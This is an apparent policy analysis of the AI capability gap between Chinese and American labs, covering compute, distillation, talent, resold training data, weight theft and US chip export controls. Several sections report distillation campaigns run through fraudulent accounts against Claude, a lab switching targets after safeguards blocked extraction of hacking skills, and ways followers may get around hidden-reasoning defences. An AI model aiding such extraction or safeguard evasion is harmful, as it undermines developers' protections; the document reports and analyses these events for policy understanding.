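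Ho adds that rich laboratories probably have the best researchers. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and still earn about twice as much after adjusting for living costs. He also notes that OpenAI and Google developed modern Transformer-based language models, scaling laws (formulas for how performance improves with compute) and reasoning models. He thinks the richer laboratories are, if anything, likely to innovate faster, though he calls his evidence limited.

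A reasonable counterargument, part of which Ho makes himself, is that a shortage of chips pushes a laboratory to look for savings and try risky ideas, whereas a company about to start an enormous training run has more to lose if an unusual method fails. Two well-known examples from DeepSeek are Multi-head Latent Attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while it runs, and GRPO, which simplifies the trial-and-error stage of training by removing a second model that would otherwise judge progress. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* says that Chinese laboratories lead the world in research on making models more efficient, but argues that they mostly use it to build products that imitate American ones.

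Published methods can save a lot of compute. A forum comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, credits a training procedure called Muon with roughly a twofold saving. It also cites an example where better training recipes saved more than tenfold in compute on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, without distillation or AI-generated training data. In the formula, a twofold saving corresponds to about three months and a tenfold saving to about 10.

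But those savings only shorten the lag if the leaders don't get them too. Once DeepSeek publishes a method, OpenAI can use it, and the ratio of effective compute returns to where it was. ChinaTalk makes this point and adds that American innovations far outnumber Chinese ones. American companies publish less of what they find, so the count may understate the American total, which would support Ho's side of the argument.

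Skill varies between companies. Epoch tentatively estimates an eightfold difference in training compute between Grok 4 and GPT-5, which would be equivalent to nine months in the formula. So a skilled Chinese laboratory could beat a wasteful American one with much more compute, but it would have to beat the most efficient American laboratory to reduce the lag behind the frontier.

### Comparing the baseline with the measured gap

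Epoch AI measured an average Chinese lag of seven months, five or six months shorter than a baseline of 12 or 13. Copying is one possible explanation. The formula also gives seven months if algorithms improve about 23-fold a year, or if Chinese laboratories use compute about 3.3 times as efficiently as American ones. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) strongly disputes that distillation is the main driver of Chinese progress. Anyone who agrees has to accept one of the other two explanations, point to another kind of copying, or reject the 16-fold ratio.

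Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, gives a lower baseline. He estimates in Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* that a gap of three to six months could almost double without distillation, to just under six to 12 months.

However, the formula describes when a rival would actually have a capability, so the fairer comparison is with the corrected gap of about 11 months rather than the raw gap of seven months. Copying saves Chinese laboratories only about one month if the baseline is 12 months, but about seven if it is 18 months, as IFP's lower growth rate implies.

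## How much distillation shortens the gap

Distillation is the best-documented way that Chinese laboratories copy American ones, and it probably saves them between two and eight months. American laboratories accuse Chinese ones of distilling their models on an enormous scale, and cite message counts as evidence. To convert those counts into months saved, we would need to know how much a model gains from each message, and there is little published evidence on that.

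### Why imitation is cheaper than trial and error

Distillation trains a language model to continue text that a stronger model wrote, much as early training teaches it to continue text from the internet. A developer sends the stronger model many problems, saves the answers (with the reasoning steps, if it can get them) and trains its own model to produce similar ones.

Frontier laboratories have no stronger model to copy, and they have nearly run out of useful text on the internet. They increasingly rely on *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. Hindustan Times reports that American firms now use more than half of their compute for such methods, up from 5% in early 2024.

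Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute because most attempts at a hard problem fail. If a model solves a problem once in 50 attempts, a laboratory that trains it by trial and error has to generate about 50 attempts for each good solution. A follower can instead buy one or two answers from a model that already solves the problem reliably. The leader's chips generate those answers, so the follower can use its own chips for something else. If frontier laboratories keep putting more of their compute into reinforcement learning, followers will save more by skipping part of that training.

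Followers can also use a stronger model to write practice problems, remove errors from training data and grade their own model's attempts, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS. Grading matters more as the problems get harder. A simple program can check that 1 + 2 = 3, but judging whether a model has translated a large program into another programming language without breaking anything takes a very capable judge. So distillation can improve a follower's reinforcement learning as well as replace some of it.

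### What DeepSeek's smaller models gained

The clearest public evidence comes from DeepSeek, which trained several of Alibaba's smaller Qwen models on the outputs of its own R1. One small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after training on 800,000 examples, according to Hindustan Times. Epoch AI's Anson Ho compares the distilled models with R1 on three tests: AIME, a difficult school mathematics contest; MATH, an easier set of contest problems; and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Size here means the number of parameters a model uses at a time.

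| Model | Size | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Smaller models lose more, and how much they lose depends heavily on the test. The smallest model still solves 84% of the MATH problems but only 29% of the AIME problems. On GPQA's four-choice questions, it scores less than nine points above the 25% expected from guessing. Even the 32-billion-parameter model, which is almost as large as R1 by this measure, scores lower than R1 on all three tests.

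Ho also estimated how much compute the distilled models saved compared with ordinary models of equal skill. The distilled models needed several times less pretraining compute on GPQA and at least hundreds of times less on MATH. Because the estimates varied so much between tests, he distrusts them and also looked for evidence on broader ability. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Its developers used other methods besides distillation, so he treats sixfold as an upper limit on the saving from distillation in that case. OpenAI distils its smaller "mini" models from its larger ones, and people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. However, the mini models do noticeably worse on some other tests, especially those that require recalling facts.

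Ho concludes that distillation probably makes a follower's compute go several times further, but not ten times, across a broad range of skills. The gain can be much larger for a single narrow skill. He would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its source could keep the same range of skills.

### Why copying does not lead to overtaking

A model trained only to imitate another gets no examples of anything the other model cannot do. Zhang Yiming, the founder of the Chinese company ByteDance, told his staff in July 2026 that distillation would at best let the company keep closing the gap and that truly surpassing the frontier that way would be difficult, according to a paraphrase in the news outlet LatePost.

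This limit applies only to imitation. Once its model is close to the source, a follower can continue with its own reinforcement learning, which is more productive from a better starting point because the model solves more of the practice problems. But the follower then needs the same training environments as the leader and has to pay for the failed attempts. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, argues that models usually need large-scale reinforcement learning to reason well across many settings, so a follower cannot avoid that cost altogether. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board, similarly said in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that a company can use distillation to speed up or skip some phases of development but not to "steal" a whole model.

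### What Anthropic has disclosed

The most detailed accusations come from Anthropic. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), it said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, mainly to collect examples of reasoning, coding and tool use. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) named seven Chinese laboratories and gave counts for five of them.

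| Company | February 2026 | September 2026 | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu AI | Not named | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count | |

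The September counts add up to about 190 million exchanges, which Hindustan Times reported as more than 180 million. Each count is a minimum, and the periods they cover differ greatly in length. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but it averaged more than 860,000 exchanges a day, compared with about 250,000 for Moonshot and about 1.6 million for Alibaba. Anthropic had already accused Alibaba in June of 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. That period overlaps with the September one, so adding the two figures would count some exchanges twice.

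The number of exchanges is a poor measure of training data. Lambert estimated that the 16 million exchanges in the February disclosure came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens, or roughly 9,000 to 25,000 tokens each. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would then be at most about four billion tokens, less than the 6.4 billion that Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used for the imitation stage of R1's training. MiniMax's 13 million would be at least 120 billion. DeepSeek therefore probably did not collect more than R1's dataset, although CNAS, which divides the total by three, concludes that each company collected far more. By July, DeepSeek would have been collecting more than R1's dataset every day.

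The September figures include many exchanges that the companies may not have used as examples for their models to imitate. Anthropic says that Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean data it had already collected. Anthropic also says that DeepSeek and Moonshot passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and sent back Claude's answers. In Moonshot's case, it says only that the company saved at least some of those answers.

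A follower can start copying a new model as soon as it comes out. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Most of the time needed to match a public model by distillation is therefore spent collecting data and training on it.

### How reliable the accusations are

All these counts come from Anthropic, which says it identified the companies with high confidence from technical records and, in February, sometimes with help from other companies that had seen the same behaviour. But Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, supports stricter export controls, and has asked Congress to make large-scale distillation illegal. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the Washington think tank SCSP, describes the February and June figures as a provider's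 allegations that nobody has independently verified. OpenAI and Google have reported similar campaigns, which gives Anthropic's account some support. Some Chinese models occasionally identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT, but this is weak evidence of a deliberate campaign because it could also happen if text from those models had spread across the internet.

Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the September accusations, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). On 1 August an article in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory magazine, had dismissed American claims that distillation is theft of intellectual property. AI Under Heaven reports that the article called distillation a legitimate technical practice that keeps AI development open to the whole world. That argument defends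 the practice without denying any particular campaign. Few Chinese researchers think training on American models is wrong, Hindustan Times reports, because American companies built those models from internet data they did not pay for.

### Estimates in months

Nobody has directly measured how far behind Chinese labs would be without distillation. CNAS explains that this would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. Outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Available estimates instead start from the compute gap or a measured lag.

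| Source | Starting point | Time that distillation saves followers |
|---|---|---|
| IFP, according to ChinaTalk | 13-month lead from compute alone | About 6.5 months |
| American industry estimate cited by IFP | 8-month lead | About 7 months |
| Saif Khan, in Hindustan Times | Lag of 3 to 6 months | Up to almost 3 to 6 months |
| Epoch AI's several-fold gain, converted | Compute goes 3 to 6 times further | About 5 to 8 months |

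The last row is a conversion, not Ho's own forecast. It uses the compute lag formula, replacing the leader's advantage with the efficiency gain and assuming that effective compute grows 15-fold a year. A threefold gain is then worth about five months, a sixfold gain about eight, and a tenfold gain, which Ho doubts, about ten.

The close agreement between IFP and Epoch is weaker evidence than it seems, because both relied on DeepSeek's experiments with R1. In those experiments, DeepSeek distilled its own model, R1, into small Qwen models, with complete access to R1's reasoning. A Chinese laboratory distilling Claude usually sees less of the reasoning, which should make distillation less effective. But it may be training a much larger model, and larger models keep more of what they copy. It isn't clear which difference matters more.

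IFP's two figures imply a lag of 6.5 months, close to the seven-month average that Epoch AI measured. But the true lag may be nearer 11 months after correcting for private tests and unreleased models. In that case, distillation and all other copying would shorten a 13-month baseline by only about two months. ChinaTalk estimates that copying saves somewhat more than 6.5 months, since followers also gain from falling prices for training data and from leaked research. If the lag is 11 months, that would require a compute baseline well over 13 months. Distillation is usually estimated to save about six months, but a range of two to eight months fits the evidence better.

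SCSP gives the gap in ECI points, not months. On its approximate chart, Chinese models were about 26 points behind in September 2023, 3 behind when R1 came out in January 2025, and 9 behind in November 2025. SCSP warns that this does not show that distillation caused the narrowing. Anthropic published its first counts 13 months after the gap was at its smallest, so they are probably little evidence of how Chinese laboratories narrowed it. However, OpenAI was already complaining about distillation in early 2025.

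Anthropic has given a much larger figure, arguing that the United States and its allies might "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months. That would require action against both distillation and the evasion of export controls, so the figure does not measure the effect of distillation alone. The effects of distillation and export-control evasion are hard to separate even for one model. In a discussion published by CFR, an American foreign-policy think tank, Chris McGuire said the White House had attributed Kimi K3's performance both to banned American chips in Thailand and to data taken illicitly from American laboratories.

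### The case that distillation matters less

In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026), testimony published by the Brookings Institution, Kyle Chan told a House committee in April that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent and does not fully explain Chinese progress. He pointed to original Chinese research that American researchers recognise, and said other likely causes included efficiency gains, smuggled chips and rented foreign computers. Toner thought distillation was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies keep up, and considered several other factors at least as important.

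Both testified before Anthropic published the September figures, which were about 12 times the February total. The larger figures show that the companies valued the data, but they do not refute either witness, because neither claimed that distillation was rare. CNAS argues that companies in such a competitive market would be making a remarkable strategic mistake if this effort gained them nothing. This is a persuasive argument that distillation helps, but a gain of only two months might justify the effort for a company trying to beat its nearest rivals.

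*Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* rejects the idea that distillation is the main driver of Chinese progress. Evidence from Chinese sources suggests otherwise. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung 2026) studied Chinese academic and industry papers from 2024 to 2026 and called distillation essential to the rise of Chinese models. CNAS quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, as saying that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts".

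ByteDance is the closest thing to a test of how much distillation helps, because in a July speech Zhang banned its AI division from distilling any outside company's models. AI Under Heaven reports that ByteDance had distilled OpenAI's products before it prohibited copying closed models in 2023. The Information reported that ByteDance widened the ban to avoid angering the White House, while LatePost emphasised Zhang's view that copying could not take the company past the frontier. Zhang acknowledged that giving up distillation was causing ByteDance to fall behind, Hindustan Times reports, though the company has other income and can afford to offer weaker models for a while.

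If ByteDance's models fall further behind those of Chinese rivals with similar compute, that would be decent evidence that distillation shortens the gap by months. If they catch up, that would support Chan and Toner. But one company's results could also reflect many other differences, such as its choice of products or its researchers.

Distillation probably also shortens the gap more in some skills than in others. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese laboratories have copied most heavily in agentic coding, where a model works through a long programming task by itself, and that they are closest to the frontier there. MiniMax, for instance, concentrated on coding and tool use. But Chinese developers may be closest in coding because they put their limited resources into the skills that earn money, as CNAS notes about a similar pattern.

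Hacking is a more complicated case. Anthropic says that before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable, gave up because of the model's safeguards, and turned to the leading model of another American laboratory. Anthropic observed no attempts to distil Mythos Preview, which the public could not use. Yet Zhipu reported that GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview's score on ExploitBench. If both accounts are right, a follower can come close to a model it never had access to, perhaps by copying a public model with similar skills.

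### Whether the countermeasures will last

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI made distillation much harder. Both now hide their models' full reasoning and use automatic systems to detect attempts to extract it. Claude summarises its reasoning before it answers, which makes a saved conversation less useful as training data. Anthropic also asks suspicious accounts to verify their identity and has begun charging for requests that Claude refuses as suspected distillation.

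Anthropic says early evidence suggests that these measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. The measures may cost Anthropic 5 to 7% of its revenue, Hindustan Times reports. OpenAI says that testers it asked to recover hidden reasoning used to succeed 54% of the time and now succeed less than 1% of the time, according to ChinaTalk. These are again the companies' own figures, and Anthropic expects that "attackers will find ways around these safeguards".

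Even a large percentage cut may leave enough data to be useful. A 90% cut to the 190 million exchanges in the September report would leave 19 million, more than the entire February total. A 99% cut would leave 1.9 million, which at Lambert's estimated length would still be at least 17 billion tokens, more than twice R1's imitation dataset. Matching today's frontier models probably takes far more data than R1 needed, and the summaries are worth less than full reasoning, so the remaining data would not be equivalent to what the companies collected earlier. Still, cutting the data by 90% does not necessarily cut followers' gains by 90%. How much the gains fall also depends on how much compute the follower has for training, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes.

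Hiding a model's reasoning protects some skills better than others. In mathematics, a follower mostly wants the reasoning, since the answer may be a single number. In coding, ChinaTalk points out, the customer has to receive the finished code and usually sees the actions the model took to produce it. A follower can test the code and train on what works. Hiding the reasoning may therefore give the least protection to agentic coding, the skill most useful for automating AI research.

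A follower can also copy an American model indirectly. CNAS notes that once one Chinese developer has absorbed a capability, others can distil it from that developer's model. If one laboratory gets around the restrictions and publishes its weights, the rest can benefit.

If the countermeasures work and distillation had been worth six months, the backward-looking gap would widen gradually, because models that companies have already trained keep what they learned. Even if Chinese progress stopped, the gap could grow by only one month each month. If Chinese laboratories continued at half the leaders' speed, the extra six months would take a year to appear. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, weeks after Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their defences, so the new restrictions probably had little effect on it. Models that Chinese laboratories train mostly on data from 2027 will be a better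 test of the restrictions.

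## How ideas, people, data and stolen weights spread

Even if Anthropic and OpenAI stopped distillation completely, followers could still learn from published research, hire the leaders' staff, buy the same training data or steal a finished model. ChinaTalk calls all of this "drafting", after cyclists who ride close behind a leader to face less wind. A rival that has to rebuild a method from hints may need half a year, while one that steals the weights can run the model almost immediately.

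### Learning that something works

In late 2020 DeepMind showed that AlphaFold 2, its program for predicting the shapes of proteins, was far better than anything before it. DeepMind disclosed roughly what kind of neural network it had used, but not the network's exact structure or how it was trained. Within seven months a small team of academics had built a similar program, RoseTTAFold, according to Epoch AI's Anson Ho. On a standard measure of how closely predicted shapes match real ones, RoseTTAFold scored about 80% and AlphaFold 2 about 90%. The academics trained RoseTTAFold for four weeks on 64 chips, which Ho estimates was about half the compute that AlphaFold 2 needed. DeepMind published the missing details on 15 July 2021, the same day the academics published their paper, so nobody knows how long the academics would have needed to close the 10-point gap on their own.

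Reasoning models spread faster. DeepSeek's R1 passed OpenAI's o1-mini 130 days after o1-mini's release in September 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth as much compute to train as o1, though its figure for o1 is a guess. DeepSeek also published its method in January 2025, so later developers had a recipe as well as an example. Anyone who used o1 could see that it worked on a problem for a while before answering. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), gives reasoning models as an example of an idea that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer. A small change to the training process may leave no visible sign, and rivals would probably take much longer to find it.

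Knowing that a method works saves time because most research ideas fail. Suppose ten ideas look equally promising, only one works, and each takes a month to test. A laboratory that tests them one at a time needs five and a half months on average, while a follower that knows which idea worked needs one. A follower that knows only that one of the ten works still has to search, but it has a good reason to stop other projects and test all ten at once. Ho calls this a "four minute mile" effect, because other runners soon ran a mile in under four minutes after the first one did.

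The history of o1 suggests that its announcement did a lot to help rivals catch up. According to Buck Shlegeris of the safety research organisation Redwood Research, in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, OpenAI had an early version of the method, known as Q*, by November 2023 and kept it secret for 10 months. No rival released a reasoning model during those 10 months, but DeepSeek did about four months after the announcement. Counted from Q*, OpenAI's lead over DeepSeek was therefore about 14 months. Secrecy doesn't explain all of that lead, because OpenAI also needed time to turn an early result into a product. Shlegeris has also heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed the other companies already knew about the method, which would mean it underestimated its own lead.

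### Why a follower still needs months

A follower that fully understood a new method on the day of release would still have to train a model. Ho roughly estimates that a large training run takes three months, in which time the leader would gain about 3.5 ECI points at the frontier's recent speed. He has also heard that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method about two weeks after it was announced. Anthropic released its own reasoning model more than five months after the announcement, so if the rumour is right, most of the delay came after the idea had spread.

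Followers also have to work out the details of the ideas they borrow. MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, and Ho takes this as a sign that borrowing ideas does not remove the need for experiments. DeepSeek could respond to o1 in four months partly because it could apply the new training to a suitable model it already had, DeepSeek-V3. If the first transformative system depended on an unusually large training run, a follower without a comparable model would need longer.

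Much of what went into DeepSeek-V3 came from other organisations. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) lists 17 innovations behind the model, of which DeepSeek developed five. DeepSeek's true share is probably lower, because developers tend to cite their own work. The list covers only pretraining, so it does not show who invented the later stages of training, where much of the recent progress has come from.

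### Researchers who change employers

As companies published less, staff became a more important channel. Pilz, Heim and Brown wrote in 2023 that frontier developers had become reluctant to share even basic details of their models, and that efficiency improvements were spreading mainly through employees switching companies. An employer can sue over a stolen document or a specific trade secret. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) explains that it has much less power over general skill and experience, which employees may legally take to their next job. A researcher who remembers which experiments failed can save a new employer months of work without copying a file. Elon Musk's xAI has sued OpenAI, accusing it of poaching staff, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Will Force Trade Secret Calculus Shift, Escalate Tactics*.

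Shlegeris guesses that working inside a frontier company would be as useful to him as seeing all semi-public information 2.5 months early, and says that staff he has asked give similar answers. His estimate covers information that helps with AI safety, and he has better contacts than most outsiders. It also leaves out a researcher's practical skill, which may be worth more to a rival than the information. Still, if insiders are only two or three months ahead of well-connected outsiders, a single new hire probably cannot shorten a rival's delay by much more than that.

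Moves between countries are harder to assess. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that high turnover carries knowledge quickly across borders, and reports that 47% of top AI researchers in 2022 had studied as undergraduates in China. But that percentage is weak evidence of how many go back. Ho writes that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. The United States therefore seems to gain more researchers from China than it loses to it, although a few who return could carry the most important ideas.

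Hiring from a rival can also slow that rival. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the "Months Behind" Myth in LLM Labs* reports that when an expected DeepSeek model failed to appear in early 2026, some people in the industry blamed rivals for poaching key staff, while others attributed the delay to a breakthrough that needed more work.

### Training data sold a second time

Frontier laboratories buy much of their specialised training material from outside companies. This includes examples written or graded by experts, and *training environments*, which are simulated workplaces or problem sets where a model practises by trial and error. According to ChinaTalk, sellers often offer the same material to more buyers some months later, at a much lower price. A laboratory that waits can spend the savings on something else.

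AI Proem reports prices that it heard off the record and could not verify. A frontier laboratory might pay about $10 million for a premium dataset and negotiate one to two months of exclusivity. Chinese laboratories such as Zhipu AI and MiniMax can then allegedly buy a portion for $1 million to $2 million. Some first copy a model that has already learned from the full dataset, a technique called distillation, and then buy a smaller set to fill the gaps. They aim to reach 80 to 90% of the capability for 10 to 20% of the cost.

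Temporary exclusivity on training data would produce a predictable lag. Suppose the leader buys a dataset in January with two months of exclusivity, and the follower buys it in March. If both take equally long to train, the follower finishes two months after the leader. As long as the leader keeps buying new data, the follower stays two months behind, plus the time it takes to arrange each purchase. If leaders paid for six months of exclusivity, this part of the lag would grow to six months.

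But sellers cannot resell the data a laboratory makes itself or what it learns from its own customers, so the leader may keep that advantage for much longer. These delays can overlap, because a follower can test a new method while it waits for data. Cutting off one channel therefore slows the follower only if it was waiting on that channel.

Chinese laboratories may also save time by building on each other's models. People told AI Proem that Moonshot built Kimi K2.5 on DeepSeek's V3 and that Zhipu built GLM-5 on V3.2. One person said that months of experiments could achieve less than waiting for DeepSeek's next release. AI Proem itself gives reasons for caution about these claims. For example, Nvidia says Kimi K2.5 had further pretraining on about 15 trillion tokens, which is far more work than adjusting somebody else's model.

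### Stolen weights

Theft of the weights can cut the lead almost to nothing. If a rival steals them two weeks after the leader finishes training, the lead window for that model is two weeks, even if the leader never releases it. The thief can run and adapt the model without doing the research, though its supply of chips limits how many copies it can run. The leader regains its lead with its next model unless the thief steals that one too. But a stolen model that could do AI research would also help the thief build the next one. Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* that China could steal an automated AI researcher and then move faster than the United States if it took fewer precautions.

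Stealing a training method helps a thief more slowly than stealing weights, but the advantage may last longer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a thief with the compute, data and engineers to use a better method can apply it to every later model. They think some methods keep their value for only weeks and others for years. If algorithms improve threefold a year, stealing one year of progress would save about five months by the compute-lag formula.

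Aschenbrenner expected a much larger advantage. He thought the West's lead in algorithms might, within a few years, be equivalent to having a cluster 10 or even 100 times larger, which the same formula converts to 10 or 20 months. But with algorithms improving threefold a year, that would mean being two to four years ahead in algorithms. Rivals have reproduced the most important visible ideas within months, so a lead of that size seems unlikely unless the leaders have hidden a great deal.

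Laboratories do not claim to be safe from the most capable thieves. RAND's security scale has five levels, each matched to a stronger kind of attacker. In December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two unnamed people, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Reuters could not verify the report. In RAND's version of the scale for protecting methods, level 3 is meant to stop insiders and organised criminals, and the top two levels might require help from national security agencies.

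Anthropic's account is consistent with that rating. Its August 2026 risk report describes protections against criminals, activists and corporate spies, but not against sophisticated insiders or the most advanced state attackers, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic says no frontier developer can currently stop such attackers. It also expects the incentive to steal weights to grow as companies make distillation harder, so theft could become a larger part of the problem.

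Some security failures have already become public. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic gained unauthorised access to several models, including Claude Mythos Preview, which they could reach for about two weeks. According to rud.is, they did not get the weights, and Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reports that in July, security researchers looking for flaws to report to OpenAI took less than three days to get into the accounts of some of its users, including employees. One of the researchers estimated that the work would have taken him two to three months without an AI model.

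The best-known leak of weights happened in March 2023, when LLaMA, a model that Meta had meant only for approved researchers, spread across the internet and became the basis for many other models. Official warnings go further but give little detail. In Paris in 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that authoritarian regimes had "stolen and used AI" for military, intelligence and surveillance purposes, but the passage Anthropic quotes in its statement on open-weight models names no company or model. A state that had stolen a frontier model would have good reason to hide it, so the lack of a public case is only weak evidence that no theft has happened.

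### Whether secrecy is lengthening the delay

In theory, secrecy should slow followers down. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) presents a model in which people innovate through either small refinements or larger leaps. In this model, anyone can refine the best solution when it is public, but if its owner hides it, others have to beat it without seeing it. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) notes that leading companies were already publishing fewer papers on their improvements, but also that researchers had replicated breakthroughs from very little information.

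*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that a meaningful part of efficiency gains comes from individual developers' private methods, so technology may spread more slowly than people often assume. However, it attributes progress at the frontier mainly to compute and finds that better methods have their largest effects below the frontier, where they make existing capabilities cheaper. Secrecy may therefore do more to delay cheap copies of a model than to protect the leader's position. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) similarly argues that private innovations could slow smaller developers considerably, but that these developers would still catch up eventually as long as some progress is shared.

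The measured gaps have not grown steadily since late 2024, although one might expect them to if secrecy were having a large effect. But distillation could be hiding that effect. Shlegeris notes that because open-weight developers probably distil a lot, the gap in capability understates how far behind they are in algorithms.

Ho points out that ideas and staff move in both directions. American laboratories read Chinese papers and can study Chinese open-weight models, and researchers move from smaller laboratories to richer ones as well as the other way. He doubts that copying methods helps followers enough to make up for a tenfold difference in compute. If American companies keep publishing less while Chinese companies keep publishing their methods, the exchange will increasingly favour the Americans.

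Competition has so far limited how long companies keep finished models secret. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before it released the model, and Shlegeris doubts that it could wait that long now. He expects the pressure to ease if one company gains a clear lead, for example because its AI systems are speeding up its research. That company could use its best models internally and release weaker ones. Followers have needed four to seven months to copy a visible breakthrough, and that period would begin only once they learned of the breakthrough.

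## US chip export controls and China's lag

A Chinese lab that has copied or stolen an American method still needs chips to use it, and American law limits how many it can buy. These *export controls* are the cause of China's lag that the US government can change most directly. They had probably added two to six months to the lag by autumn 2026. This estimate is uncertain because it relies on rough figures for how much compute Chinese companies have, and because nobody can observe how China would have progressed without the controls.

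### What the controls cover

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the export control rules. A company needs a BIS licence to send a controlled product to China, and BIS normally refuses one for the most advanced AI chips.

BIS limits the *total processing performance* (TPP) of finished chips. TPP is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 16,000. Since 2023 BIS has also limited performance relative to chip size, because buyers could otherwise match one restricted chip by combining several smaller ones.

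An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips that sits beside the processor. Without it, the processor spends much of its time waiting for data. The US has banned the sale of HBM to China since December 2024, according to 80,000 Hours.

Other controls cover the machines that make chips. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light to print circuits, and only the Dutch company ASML builds them. The American and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019. Chinese factories can still buy many older machines that use deep ultraviolet light, which IFP considers the most important chokepoint the United States has left partly open.

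Until November 2026, the controls did not clearly apply to renting chips, so a Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could pay for time on one in a Malaysian data centre.

### The rules from 2022 to 2026

Early controls covered chip-making machines and particular companies, such as Huawei in 2019. On 7 October 2022, BIS released controls on exports of advanced AI chips to all of China, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The same package restricted supplies to Chinese supercomputers and advanced chip factories. It also barred Americans, wherever they live, from helping such factories, according to a law firm's article on Mondaq, *Expanded Export Controls On Doing Business With China*.

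BIS revised the chip limits in October 2023, effective 17 November. It dropped a test based on how fast chips exchange data with each other, which manufacturers could pass by slowing only the connections. It also began to require a licence for sales to any company headquartered in China, including its subsidiaries in other countries, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023). On 2 December 2024 BIS added 140 entities, most of them Chinese, to its trade blacklist and extended the equipment controls to more foreign-made machines, according to Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology*.

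In 2025 the US government reversed several of its decisions on chip exports. The outgoing Biden administration published BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) on 15 January. The rule would have extended chip licensing to most of the world and, for the first time, controlled the weights of some advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced on 13 May that it would withdraw the rule, according to Mondaq's *Post-Recission*, and never enforced it.

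In April 2025 the Commerce Department also began requiring a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits. The department lifted the restriction in July, but China then restricted H20 imports. A September 2025 rule extended the blacklist to companies' affiliates, but BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November (Federal Register, 2025).

In January 2026, BIS (2026) agreed to consider exports to China case by case, subject to conditions, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory speed. These include Nvidia's H200, which has about the same TPP as the H100 but more memory. Few of these chips seem to have reached data centres in China. US regulators require Chinese buyers to use their H200s inside China, while Beijing has told Chinese companies to keep Nvidia hardware for their operations abroad, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei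 expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Nvidia told investors it expected no data-centre revenue from China.

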